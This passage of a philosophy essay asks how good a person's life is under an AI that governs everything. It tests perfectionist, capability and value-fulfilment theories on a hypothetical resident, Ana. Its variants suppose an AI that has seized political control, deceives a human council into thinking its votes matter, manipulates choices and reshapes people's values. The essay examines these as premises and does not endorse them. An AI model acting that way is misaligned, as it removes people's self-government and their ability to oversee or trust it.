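This evidence shows that many people will keep working hard at something after a machine has surpassed them, so Ana's neighbours won't necessarily give up and watch television. It doesn't show that what they do is good for them, because people also persist with gambling and sometimes abandon things that were doing them good. So neither Lee's retirement nor the crowds on chess websites proves whether such games are still worth playing.

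The comparison between chess players and bridge engineers is also limited because people need bridges for practical purposes but never needed chess games for them, so computers took away very little of what made chess worth playing. Karlan's example of AlphaFold is closer to Ana's situation. This program predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out with great skill and ingenuity. They could still do this as a puzzle, but universities pay biologists because their results are useful, and are unlikely to pay for the puzzle. In the test case the AI supports everyone, so biologists wouldn't need to be paid for it. If they carried on predicting proteins by hand, that would suggest that people can enjoy such work when nobody needs it. If most of them took up chess instead, it would suggest that being needed was a large part of the attraction. To find out which group was better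 off, we would still have to decide what makes an achievement good for the person who achieves it.

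## Can practical reason be exercised well when little depends on it?

Perfectionists value achievements because achieving things exercises capacities central to human nature. The capacity most at risk in Ana's life is practical reason, which people use to decide what to aim at and how to achieve it. She still has it under the AI, but few of the decisions left to her matter much to anyone beyond her family and friends.

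### From Aristotle to Kraut

Perfectionism goes back to Aristotle's function argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A flute player has a characteristic activity, or function (*ergon* in Greek), and a good flute player performs it well. Aristotle argued that human beings, simply as human beings, also have a function, which is activity guided by reason. He ruled out taking in food and growing because plants do that too, and perceiving because other animals do that. He concluded that the human good consists in performing activity guided by reason well over a complete life.

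Both steps are open to objection. An activity can be unique to humans without being valuable, as forging banknotes is. And being a good example of a kind may not benefit the individual, so a sheepdog that herds brilliantly may be no better off than one that sleeps by the fire.

Thomas Hurka avoided the first objection in *Perfectionism* (1993) by asking which capacities are essential to humans, whether or not other beings share them. His answer includes theoretical rationality, which people use to form beliefs, and practical rationality. The second objection doesn't apply to him, because he rejects the idea of what is "good for" a person and asks only what makes a life good. Von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success* still treats the theory as one about wellbeing, because Hurka is interested in the same questions as other theorists of wellbeing.

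Richard Kraut reached a similar view in *What Is Good and Why* (2007) without trying to derive it from a neutral description of human nature. He thinks living things flourish by developing and using their powers. Humans flourish by developing, using and enjoying their bodily, sensory, emotional, social and intellectual powers. Kraut would probably judge Ana's life more favourably than someone who cares mainly about reason would, because on his view swimming, playing the cello and loving her daughter all count in themselves as part of flourishing.

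### Having a capacity and using it

Aristotle observed that a person might have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would say he was living well. Having a capacity is therefore different from exercising it, and both are different from training it, which people do to be able to do something later.

Ana trained her judgment during her years on the council. If she now leaves every decision to the AI, she will still have that judgment but won't use it. Her daughter may never train her own. The AI can't give her trained judgment, because many perfectionist goods require self-direction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out. Other people can only provide good conditions for someone's development.

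The AI might offer her daughter a simulated town to govern, with floods, budgets and angry residents. Pilots learn in simulators, but they expect to fly real aircraft afterwards. If governing the simulated town is only training, she could spend her whole life preparing for something that never happens. But she may not need a real town if governing the simulated one already counts as exercising practical reason.

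### Two plans with the same score

Hurka measures practical rationality by two formal properties of a person's goals, which don't depend on whether the goals are worth having.

One property is a goal's extent, meaning how much time and how many places, objects and people it involves. In a lecture, Hurka (2024) explains that other animals can intentionally affect only their immediate surroundings, so pursuing distant goals exercises powers they lack. He suggests this may be why Aristotle and other classical philosophers treated political life as the best example of a practical life. A single vote in parliament can achieve a goal that involves a whole society for decades.

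This gives perfectionists a reason to regret the loss of collective control even for people who never wanted it. Nobody under the AI can help decide how a country will live in fifty years, but people can still have some long-range goals, such as keeping a language alive. Hurka finds value in carrying on a tradition, though he thinks Scheffler exaggerates how much people's activities depend on future generations. He says he would go on playing golf if humanity were about to die out. He also says he doesn't know how much weight extent should have. For knowledge, he thinks each addition to extent must be worth less than the last, up to a limit. If the same is true of goals, losing a share in humanity's future is a limited loss for any one person.

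The other property, which Hurka thinks may matter more, is how many lesser goals a person achieves as means to a larger one. In a simplified model, each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal that served as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. If six of them are direct means to the seventh, the total is 13. If they form three levels, with one at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom, the total is 17. Variety and precision add more. An assembly-line worker may make thousands of movements to earn a day's pay, but they add little because they are nearly all alike.

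Suppose that before the AI took over, Ana ran a programme to build bridges. Her main goal was to get them built, which took sound plans and a majority on the council. She had to survey the river and test the steel to make the plans, and agree on a budget and win over the farmers to get the majority. Under the AI, she runs a league for an elaborate outdoor game. She wants to complete a season, which takes fair rules and enough teams. She has to test the scoring, train referees, recruit captains and find pitches.

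| Ana's plan | Four lowest goals | Two middle goals | Main goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge programme before the AI | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Game league under the AI | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Bridge programme when the AI deceives her | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

In the last row, Ana persuades the council and draws up her plans, but the AI builds what it had already chosen. Hurka gives a competent but unsuccessful pursuit about half the value of a success, and failing to reach the top goal doesn't reduce the value of the lower ones. By this measure, the lie reduces the total value by a fifth.

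The bridges have greater extent than the league, since they may serve a whole town for a century. But Ana could make the league larger and design it to last for generations, and then even this difference might disappear.

### What real results add

Hurka doesn't think formal measures such as complexity and difficulty are enough to determine an activity's value. In *Games and the Good*, his exchange with Tasioulas, he compares liberating a nation from oppression with winning a high-level chess tournament, supposing that the two are equally complex and difficult. Liberation produces a great good, and he argues that this also makes the activity better in itself. He supports this with Parfit's example of a man who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If the city survives after his death because of his efforts, his life seems better than if it had been destroyed.

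Ana's league lacks this extra value, as would any bridge she built for a town that didn't need one. Hurka accepts that a world where people can cure diseases by pressing a button lacks the good of curing them through skill, but he thinks that world may still be better on balance.

Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, comparing the structure of the league with that of a bridge programme overlooks the main good in the league.

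### Reasoning well in a game

The example of Venice concerns how good a person's activity is, which may differ from how well she reasons. Von Kriegstein imagines two equally strong candidates who apply to the same university in successive years. The university accepts the first but rejects the second, only because it has reserved an unusual number of places for rowers in the second year. Only the first achieves her goal, but it is hard to believe that she has exercised her capacities any better.

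Von Kriegstein uses this example against perfectionists, since most people think success matters and perfectionists seem unable to explain why. But a perfectionist could accept the conclusion and take what might be called an internal view, on which exercising practical reason well depends only on how well a person deliberates. Ana weighs the same evidence with the same care before the AI and in the deceived variant, so on this view she does equally well in both. She can do as well in the informed variant by running her league.

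The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of games helps explain how people can reason seriously about something that doesn't matter. In *Games and the art of agency*, he argues that a game designer sets players' goals and abilities, and that players can take on these goals temporarily for the sake of the experience. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, explains that in what Nguyen calls striving play, a player may care intensely about winning during the game, but only so that she can go through the process of trying to win. She stops caring when the game ends. Ana can therefore think hard about a match without believing that the fate of the town depends on it.

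The internal view still needs a standard of difficulty. Hurka points out that a novice who picks the right holds on an easy climb has chosen just as correctly as an expert on a hard one, yet nobody values the two climbs equally. Ana hardly uses her reason when she decides correctly between soup and salad. But governing small matters can be difficult. Twenty neighbours who disagree about a shared garden may need as much patience and ingenuity as a council setting a budget.

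Games are less good at creating pressure. Hurka notes that a five-foot putt in practice is nothing like the same putt to win the Open Championship, and that most people need something extra at stake before they feel seriously stressed. Golfers often play for money for this reason. Money might not work as well in a world where everyone has plenty, but people could still play for the respect of their friends.

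### What is left to decide

On an external view, exercising practical reason well consists partly in dealing successfully with real goods and harms. The natural source for this view is Aristotle, who thought practical wisdom was concerned with what is good and bad for human beings and gave the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example of someone who had it. He also thought that political wisdom was the same state of mind as practical wisdom, applied to a city rather than to one's own life.

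Hurka reports Nguyen's idea that games free people from the constant demand to balance conflicting values. That is part of their attraction, but Aristotle thought practical wisdom was largely for balancing values. A chess player never has to choose between saving her bishop and keeping a promise, whereas Ana, in running a league, may have to decide whether to put a lonely beginner on a team that badly wants to win, with no rule for how much his loneliness matters.

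Aristotle also distinguished choosing from wishing. People can wish for things they can't control, such as a particular athlete's victory, but they deliberate about and choose only what they think is up to them. Informed Ana can wish for sensible flood rules, and even work out what they should be, but she can't choose them. Deceived Ana thinks she is choosing them. Managed Ana's position is worse in one way, because even her private choices may be responses the AI arranged.

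The external view is too demanding because it includes the word "successfully". A doctor who treats a patient well has surely exercised practical reason even if the patient dies. A more plausible version requires only that something important depends on the decision. The philosopher George Sher, whom von Kriegstein discusses, thinks practical reason aims at basing decisions on the weightiest combination of reasons, which someone can do and still fail. Ana would then need weighty reasons to respond to, and she has them in her private life. She may have to decide whether to leave her husband, have another child or tell a friend that he is ruining his marriage. Although the AI can replace a house that burns down, it can't undo what she says to the friend.

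Suppose, using invented figures, that practical reason accounts for 40 of the 100 points in the best life open to Ana, and that she keeps 50 of the 60 points for her other capacities. On the internal view she might keep 34 of the 40, giving her 84 in total. On the external view she might keep 16, mostly from private decisions, giving her 66. The internal view seems right about how well Ana reasons, because moving her from a real council to a perfect imitation needn't change any step in her reasoning. It is less convincing as an account of everything that was good about serving on the council, but Hurka can explain the rest separately by the value of real results.

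Aristotle himself might not have thought Ana's loss so serious. He ranked contemplation above politics, partly because statesmen work for ends beyond their own activity, while people engage in contemplation for its own sake. Ana has more time to contemplate than almost any Athenian had. But he would not have been satisfied with the league, because he thought it absurd to toil all one's life for amusement.

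### Courage, justice and generosity

Moral virtues seem to need some kind of trouble. Aristotle found it ridiculous to imagine the gods signing contracts, returning deposits or facing dangers, and he asked who would receive their gifts. People under the AI are safe and well supplied, but unlike the gods, they can still hurt and disappoint one another.

The AI has removed many occasions for physical courage. Ana can climb without a rope, but she isn't risking her life if the AI catches anyone who falls. She will still need courage to admit she has wronged someone, to contradict a friend in front of others, or to face her own death, which the AI has only postponed.

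The AI now handles justice in laws, taxes and courts, but people still divide praise, blame and attention among themselves. A mother who favours one child can do lasting damage, and Ana's league needs referees who won't favour their friends.

Generosity with money means less when the AI supplies everyone. In the *Politics*, Aristotle objected to common ownership partly because nobody can be generous without possessions to give. Ana may have possessions, but she gives up little by giving away a coat if another arrives the next morning. Giving time still requires a sacrifice, because if she spends every evening for a month with a grieving neighbour, she can't spend those evenings with her daughter.

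According to Hurka, the philosopher G. E. Moore noted that even the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain. Moore thought, plausibly in Hurka's view, that this is better than compassion for imaginary pain. People in the test case still experience grief, jealousy and rejection, so there is real pain to feel compassion for, but there are fewer of the disasters that lead strangers to help each other.

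Ana's daughter may be at a greater disadvantage than Ana. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things. A child who meets few serious tests may never acquire virtues that her mother already has but gets fewer chances to use.

### Pleasure, pain and convenient lists

Perfectionists find it hard to explain why pleasure is good for people and pain is bad. People can enjoy a hot bath without using much reason, and a toothache is bad even for someone who still reasons well. Von Kriegstein describes three responses. Some perfectionists, including Kraut, deny that pleasure as such is good. A second response is to adjust the theory to cover at least some pleasures, and Kraut's theory also does this for the pleasure people take in using their powers. The third is to accept pleasure as a separate good, as Hurka later did, so perfectionism explains only part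 of what makes a life go well.

In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford (2017) argues that objections to perfectionism based on pleasure and preference fail. Pain may be harder for her to explain. In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher (2022) considers her account the most sophisticated perfectionist attempt to explain why pain is bad, but argues that it leaves some bad pains unexplained.

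These disagreements affect the verdict on Ana's comfort. If pleasure has no value in itself, her warm house and good meals matter only because they make activity possible, and a neighbour who spends his days contentedly in front of a screen has very little wellbeing. If pleasure is a separate good, his life may be well above the neutral level, though far below what it could be.

Critics also object that human nature may include capacities that do not benefit the people who exercise them. Von Kriegstein imagines scientists discovering that discriminating against outsiders is central to human nature. Most people would rather reject perfectionism than conclude that such discrimination is good for those who practise it. Bradford argues that a sophisticated version of this "wrong properties" objection fails.

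Von Kriegstein mainly criticizes how perfectionists defend their theory. They often recommend it because it explains why familiar goods, such as knowledge and achievement, belong on the list. But if they adjust their account of human nature to produce the list they wanted, the match is no evidence for the theory. The same mistake would be easy to make with Ana. Aristotle called humans political animals, so a perfectionist could add collective self-government to the central capacities and conclude that the AI's rule stunts everyone. Without some other reason to think self-government central, the perfectionist would only be restating a dislike of the AI's rule. The external view of practical reason also needs independent support.

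A simple perfectionist also has trouble placing any life below the neutral level. If exercising human capacities is the only good and nothing is positively bad, the lowest possible score is zero, and Ana is well above it. Bradford avoids this problem by counting failure as positively bad and, according to von Kriegstein, treats false belief as its counterpart for theoretical reason. Deceived Ana has many failures and false beliefs whenever the council meets, so on this view her evenings there could be worse for her than evenings asleep. They would have to be very bad to outweigh her friendships, her music and everything else she still does well.

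## Does the capability approach accept goods provided without freedom?

Perfectionists judge Ana's life by how well she uses her powers, whereas capability theorists start from what she is really free to do and be. They could therefore find fault with her life even if the AI gives her everything she needs. The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach in the 1980s because he thought income and happiness were poor measures of how people are doing. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, attribute to it the claims that the freedom to achieve wellbeing is of primary moral importance and that we should understand wellbeing in terms of capabilities and functionings.

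A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being healthy or cycling to work. Some functionings are bad, and *Functionings and capabilities* (Robeyns, 2014) lists being undernourished as an example. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to her, and she chooses one of them by living as she does. Having goods is different from both. A bicycle gives most people a way to get around, but it doesn't give one to a person without legs, even if she finds it delightful (*Sen's Capability Approach*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

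### Fasting and starving

Suppose two people eat almost nothing for a week. One has no food, while the other has plenty but is fasting for religious reasons. They would score the same on a measure of nutrition. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, argues that we must distinguish them, because only the person fasting could have eaten.

Informed Ana is well nourished and could fast if she wanted to. If the AI put nutrients in the drinking water so that nobody could go hungry even on purpose, she would be equally well nourished but have no choice about it.

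Sen doesn't require people to provide for themselves. In England and Wales, men's life expectancy rose by 6.6 and 6.5 years in the decades that included the two world wars, and by 1.2 to 4.1 years in each other decade from 1901 to 1960. Sen attributes the difference largely to rationing and public health care. He counts the extra years as a gain in freedom, since nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. By the same reasoning, the AI's food and medicine could give Ana more freedom than any government has given its citizens.

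The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen's language of capability implied an "athletic" ideal, on which people live well only if they actively bring about the good things in their lives. Pettit (2001) replies in *Capability and Freedom* that for Sen, a person's preference has to determine what happens, but she doesn't have to act on it herself. Doctors who follow an unconscious patient's known wishes respect her freedom, although she is choosing nothing at the time. So Ana can have the capability to be well fed without cooking a meal.

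### What a set of options is worth

Suppose Ana can spend a year in one of four places. The coast is worth 10 to her, the mountains 8, the city 6 and a farm 3, so she would choose the coast. A ruler then removes the other three options. (The figures are invented.)

Economists usually value a set of options by the best option in it. By this method, the set was worth 10 before and is worth 10 now, so Ana has lost nothing. Someone who also values the range of options might add a tenth of the value of each place she turns down. That would make the original set worth 11.7, so she has lost 1.7.

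Sen suggests a third method, which is to describe what Ana does more fully. He writes x/S for choosing x from a set of options S, and x/T for choosing it from a smaller set T. Going to the coast when she could have gone to the mountains is then a different functioning from going there because nowhere else was available. The distinction is substantive, since a person who has no food can't fast. If we describe functionings in this "refined" way, we can judge Ana's life by what she does and still take account of her freedom.

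The second method doesn't have to treat every extra option as a benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than the option to vote. It also reports Sen's view that getting rid of malaria increases people's capability, even though they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area.

Removing options can also change what a person wants. Sen says he might choose to read *The Times* when he could read any newspaper, but if the government banned all the others, he might want to read a banned one instead, or none at all. Similarly, Ana might have liked the coast as one of four places but refuse to go once it is the only one. A ruler who leaves her what she would have chosen from the original set may therefore give her something she no longer wants.

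In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen distinguishes the process by which a person comes to do something from the opportunities she has. A woman forced to go out when she would have gone out anyway mainly loses control over how the decision is made. If she is forced to stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she also loses much more opportunity. Managed Ana's loss is closer to that in the first case if the AI steers her towards things she would have liked anyway.

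None of this settles how much the lost options matter to Ana's wellbeing. Sen distinguishes how free a person is from how important freedom is to her wellbeing, so someone could agree that Ana is less free after the ruler's decision but deny that she is worse off. The example also has the freebie problem, so even people who prefer the larger set of options may think the difference is worth very little.

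The capability approach has an advantage in the reshaped variant. According to Robeyns, Sen argued that we should not accept a view of wellbeing on which a contented slave is leading a good life. Capability theorists can say the same of reshaped Ana, because making her content gives her no more power over her town. But she has exactly the same options as informed Ana, so if we look only at options, the AI did not harm her by altering her mind. To count the alteration as a harm, a capability theorist has to include the ability to form one's own aims among the valuable capabilities.

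### Ana's wellbeing and Ana's agency

In his Dewey Lectures, published as Sen (1985), *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen distinguishes a person's wellbeing from her agency. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* explains that her agency goals are all the goals she has reason to adopt, including those unrelated to her own wellbeing. For both wellbeing and agency, Sen also separates what she achieves from her freedom to achieve it, which makes four categories.

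| | Informed | Managed | Deceived | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing achievement | High | High | High | High |
| Wellbeing freedom | High in private life | Low | High in private life | High in private life |
| Agency achievement | Low in public life | Low in public life, doubtful in private | Low in public life, though she believes otherwise | Low in public life, if she still has reason to want self-government |
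| Agency freedom | None in public life | Low everywhere | None in public life | None in public life |

What the AI provides guarantees only the first row. If the AI also leaves Ana's private life alone, she does well in the second row too. Her agency suffers most, although the AI may achieve some of her public goals for her. If she wanted to stop the town from flooding, for example, the AI has done that. But it can't achieve her goal of governing the town with her neighbours.

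For Sen, losing agency doesn't necessarily reduce a person's wellbeing. He describes the two as different ways of seeing a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. If Ana ruined her health to restore human government, she might achieve more as an agent while her own life went worse. So Sen can say that the AI has taken something important from her without saying that she is worse off, let alone by how much.

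Wellbeing and agency can overlap, however. Sen mentions taking part in the life of the community as something people should be free to do, and Ana did this through her council meetings. If serving on the council was good for her, losing it reduces her wellbeing as well as her agency. She could regain some of that wellbeing by joining a choir, but this wouldn't help fulfil her hope that humanity will decide its own future. That part of the loss remains a loss of agency, and a welfarist, who thinks wellbeing is the only value, will give it no weight beyond its effect on her wellbeing.

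### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen leaves it to each society to decide which capabilities matter most. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) thinks this makes his approach too vague to show whether a society is just. She lists ten capabilities that she believes a life worthy of human dignity requires, and argues that a just society guarantees every citizen each of them up to some threshold.

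| Capability | Can the AI secure it by providing for people? | In the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | People live long and safely |
| Bodily health | Yes | Food, shelter and medicine are plentiful |
| Bodily integrity | Partly | The AI can prevent assaults, but Ana's freedom of movement and choices about having children depend on its restraint |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Partly | It can teach her anything, but she also needs free political and religious expression |
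| Emotions | Partly | She has people to love, but fear of the AI could blight her life |
| Practical reason | No | She has to form her own idea of a good life and plan her life herself |
| Affiliation | Partly | She has friends and equal standing among humans, but not with her ruler |
| Other species | Yes | She can live with animals and in nature |
| Play | Yes | She has more time for it than ever |
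| Control over one's environment | Politically no, materially in part | She has no effective say in government, though she may own a house and go on designing bridges |

Practical reason and political control have to come partly from Ana herself. The AI could protect her practical reason by leaving her alone, as it does in the informed variant. It interferes with her planning when it manages her, and with her idea of what is good when it reshapes her. But nothing the AI provides can restore her political control while it makes every important decision.

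Nussbaum writes that people should be able to participate "effectively" in political choices that govern their lives. She points out that women in many countries have a legal right to vote but lack the capability, for example because they risk violence if they leave home. Deceived Ana can vote safely, but she also lacks the capability because her vote has no effect.

A person who lacks this capability may not want to use it. Nussbaum mentions the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to do so. Her principle therefore protects Ana's neighbour, who never votes and hates meetings, and her daughter, who has never thought about it. The AI has taken an option from both of them, although neither would have used it.

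Nussbaum also doesn't allow a surplus of one capability to make up for a shortfall in another. As an invented example, suppose the threshold for each capability is 5 out of 10. Informed Ana scores 9 on nine of the ten capabilities and 1 on control over her environment, for a total of 82. In a poorer country that governs itself, everyone scores 6 on all ten, for a total of 60. Nussbaum would say that only the poorer country meets the minimum requirements of justice, and that giving Ana better health or more music wouldn't change this.

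Her reason is that people have a separate claim to each capability, so a society that neglects one to promote the others has failed to give its citizens something they are owed. She also doubts that we can measure such a loss by what people would pay to avoid it. She regards the vote as a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet as a trivial freedom, but a motorcyclist might pay a great deal for that freedom, while many people would pay very little to keep their vote.

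But a life below one of Nussbaum's thresholds may still be far above the neutral level. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that her standard is so demanding that no country yet meets it, though she has suggested Finland may be close. Most people alive today therefore live in societies that fail her test, and she doesn't conclude that they would be better off not existing. Failing the test shows that Ana's society is unjust, but it doesn't determine how good her life is for her.

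### Goods held at another's pleasure

Pettit describes a ruler with enormous oil revenues who decides on a whim to spend them on his poor subjects. He provides plenty of food, excellent teachers and cheap helicopter travel, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. His subjects are free to refuse all of it. They can expect to keep living well as long as he stays generous, but Pettit denies that they have the capability to live well, because their access depends entirely on his favour.

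He argues by analogy that if being free only meant getting what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in prison. Likewise, if depending on someone's favour made no difference to freedom, a subject could become free by learning to flatter the ruler. Neither of them has gained any power over what happens to him. Cohen, by contrast, thought that anyone who actually has something has access to it, however he got it.

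The AI in the test case is like Pettit's ruler, except that it never stops providing. If Pettit is right, Ana doesn't fully have any of the ten capabilities, because the AI could take them all away. That seems too strong if it means she is no better placed than someone who can't get food. Pettit allows that independence from such power comes in degrees, so a capability theorist can say that Ana has these capabilities insecurely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from the philosopher John Alexander. A disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes, because her friends always help, still lacks something that a legal right to assistance would give her.

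This kind of dependence is also dangerous in ordinary politics. Sen compares India with China, whose government provided for its people without giving them political freedom. China distributed food and health care widely, and in 1984 its life expectancy was 69 years, compared with 56 in India. But during the famine of 1958–61, which killed an estimated 16.5 million to 29.5 million people, China had a controlled press and no opposition that could force the government to change course. India had no famine after independence in 1947, and Sen gives much of the credit to its newspapers and opposition parties.

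Sen's figures don't all favour political freedom. In 1981, about 3.3 million more people died in India than would have died at China's ordinary death rate. If that excess continued, India would lose as many people every nine years as China lost in the whole famine, even on the higher estimate. Indian journalists had exposed sudden starvation but put little effective pressure on governments to end chronic hunger. Reliable provision can therefore save more lives than political freedom, even though political freedom protects people if provision suddenly fails.

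The test case rules out such a failure, so this evidence can't show that Ana is worse off as things are. The only remaining reason to think she is worse off is that she is dominated, and it is doubtful that domination makes a life worse if it never leads to interference.

### Does she need all that choice?

Choosing can be a burden, and a capability theorist doesn't have to make Ana choose everything herself. She may not want to compare forty kinds of medical treatment, and many people are glad when someone else plans a holiday. On Pettit's reading, she keeps her freedom if the AI picks a treatment at her request and she can change her mind. More options may still make her anxious, and that would count against them, because an option can add to her freedom and still leave her life worse on balance.

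The American philosopher Richard Arneson raises a more serious doubt. If health is so important, the freedom to neglect it can look like a luxury. Under the AI, a man might refuse an easy cure and die at forty. Nussbaum would respect his decision, as she would respect a religious fast, even though it leaves him with less wellbeing. Pettit answers that any power able to stop people from refusing goods could also stop them from getting goods. This gives citizens a good reason not to create such a power, but it helps Ana less because the AI already has that power, whether or not it ever forces anyone to take medicine.

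### Justice or wellbeing?

Much of this arguably concerns justice more than wellbeing. Nussbaum says she offers her list for political purposes, so that people with very different ideas of a good life can endorse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* says that people generally regard the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of wellbeing. So we shouldn't treat Nussbaum's verdict on the AI's rule as a direct measure of how well Ana's life goes.

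Sen's version is better suited to such a calculation, but he doesn't fix the weights. He hopes that public discussion will narrow the disagreement enough for people to rank some lives anyway. Suppose the only things that matter are health and political control, with weights that add up to 1. After much argument, Ana's neighbours still disagree about the weight of control, but all of them put it between one fifth and one half. (The scores are invented.)

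| Life | Health | Control | Value if control has a weight of 1/5 | Value if it has a weight of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the AI | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| The best self-governing life | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| A typical life today | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

They all rank Ana as better off than people today and worse off than she would be in the best self-governing future, but they put her shortfall anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0. The ranking also doesn't show where the neutral level lies, though a life of good health, friendship and music contains few of the bad functionings that might bring it below zero.

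Sen thinks the people concerned should settle such weights through public reasoning and democratic procedures. Ana's neighbours could still do that in the informed variant, though the AI would be free to ignore the result. In the reshaped variant, even a unanimous vote that political control doesn't matter would be poor evidence for that view.

### Whose list is it?

Some critics think Nussbaum's list is paternalistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin complained that the list hardly changed over years of discussion across cultures, and the development economist Frances Stewart suggested that it reflects the values of a typical American liberal. If Stewart is right, applying the list to Ana's daughter may only show that she doesn't live as Nussbaum would want her to.

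Nussbaum replies that the list is open to revision, and that she has left its items general so that each society can interpret them for itself. Germany, for example, can restrict some speech that the United States protects. She also asks governments to make people able to do the things on the list, without requiring them to. Some evidence suggests that political and social capabilities matter outside rich liberal countries too. When the development researcher Sabina Alkire studied aid projects in Pakistan, she found that even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material goods. Sen points to the Indian election in which voters, many of them poor, voted out Indira Gandhi's government after she had suspended civil liberties.

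Those Indian voters had known political freedom and could say what they missed, but Ana's daughter has never had it and may tell Nussbaum that she doesn't want it. Nussbaum could answer that the daughter would be free to ignore politics if she had a real vote, whereas under the AI she has no way to take part if she changes her mind. This answers the charge that Nussbaum is telling her how to live, but it doesn't show that her life would go better with an option she will never use.

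## What do theories based on a person's own values say?

Nussbaum's critics suspect that her list reflects her own values more than those of the people she applies it to. Some philosophers avoid this problem by judging each life by the values of the person living it. They also hope to improve on desire theories, which imply that an AI could make Ana's life better by giving her a craving for puzzles.

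### Wanting and valuing

In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) argues that wellbeing depends on what people value, using the example of a diner waiting for ketchup. For a minute or two, she may want it more intensely than she wants anything to do with her career. If the benefit of getting something depends on how intensely a person wants it, the waiter who brings the bottle does her a great deal of good. Raibley says a person values something if she has a favourable attitude towards it, such as love or enjoyment, and stably identifies with that attitude. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes therefore doesn't value smoking. Someone can value finishing a marathon without having any view on whether marathons matter objectively.

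The American philosopher Valerie Tiberius also thinks that valuing involves emotion and affects how people judge their lives. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she gives the example of a woman who values being a parent. The woman makes plans that include her child, enjoys their time together and is disappointed if she misses a ballet recital. When she thinks about how her life is going, she considers how she is doing as a parent.

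By these standards, Ana valued self-government. She planned her weeks around the council, was upset when it made bad decisions and thought of it when she took stock of her life. A neighbour who tells pollsters that humans should stay in charge, and then forgets about it, holds an opinion about self-government but doesn't value it.

### Tiberius, Raibley and the flood

On Tiberius's value-fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her values over time. The values have to suit her emotionally, be possible to fulfil together, and be ones she sees as making her life go well. Her best life is the one with the most value fulfilment she can get, given her personality and environment. She usually can't reach it by pursuing one value at the expense of the rest. Tiberius gives the example of a man who values both work and family. If he left his family to work all the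 time, his health would suffer and he might not get much more work done.

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, puts more weight on what the person does herself. He starts from a theory on which it is good for someone to realise her values knowingly and through her own activity, and bad for her to fail. He imagines an American who wants loggers to stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest but does nothing about it. If the loggers stop, the American gains nothing. If he had raised money that helped to stop them, he would have benefited, even though many other people helped too.

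Raibley extends this into a theory of the well-functioning agent. Such an agent realises her values, and has the health, good judgment and other traits that make her success more than luck. Her values fit together, respond to evidence and don't conflict with her basic drives and emotions. A person's life goes well to the extent that she resembles this agent.

Suppose Ana values her town's safety, and the AI protects the town from floods. Tiberius can say that the AI has fulfilled this value for her, as long as she wanted the town to be safe and didn't mind who made it safe. Raibley would say that she gains nothing from this unless she contributes. He would still count the AI's medicine as good for her in itself, because he regards health as part of what makes a person able to realise her values. But if the AI keeps someone healthy and cheerful while she does nothing about anything she cares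 about, she is very unlike his model of a flourishing person.

The two philosophers may now agree more than this example suggests. Tiberius had already written that people live well by pursuing their values as well as fulfilling them. According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (2026), the two have since co-written a chapter proposing that the most essential part of wellbeing is having values and realising them through one's own agency.

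They also agree that the lie in the deceived variant doesn't help Ana fulfil her political values. Tiberius points out that people can fail by the standards of their values without knowing it, and deceived Ana doesn't govern her town, however proud she is of her votes.

### Teresa and Viktor

People's values differ, so the AI's rule could be nearly harmless for one person and terrible for another. Teresa cares most about her large family and spends her mornings in prayer and reading. Viktor has spent forty years inventing cheap water filters and running a public health office. In the table, the first two columns show how far a person can fulfil each value, out of 10, and the last three show how important it is to each person. (All the figures are invented.)

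| Value | Under the AI | If humans ruled | Teresa | Ana | Viktor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Contemplation | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful work and invention | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Public life | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Score under the AI** | | | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| **Score if humans ruled** | | | 88 | 74 | 56 |

The AI's rule lowers Teresa's score by 6 points, Ana's by 14 and Viktor's by 34. Viktor would do fairly badly even if humans ruled, because machines would still be better inventors than he is. His life might also be below the neutral level on Raibley's theory, which holds that failing by one's own values is bad in itself. If each missing point counted against Viktor as much as each point he has counts for him, his score would be minus 56, though his good health would offset some of this.

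The verdict for humanity as a whole therefore depends on how many people are like Teresa and how many are like Viktor. If eight people in ten were like Teresa, one like Ana and one like Viktor, the average loss would be 9.6 points. If eight in ten were like Viktor, one like Teresa and one like Ana, it would be 29.2 points.

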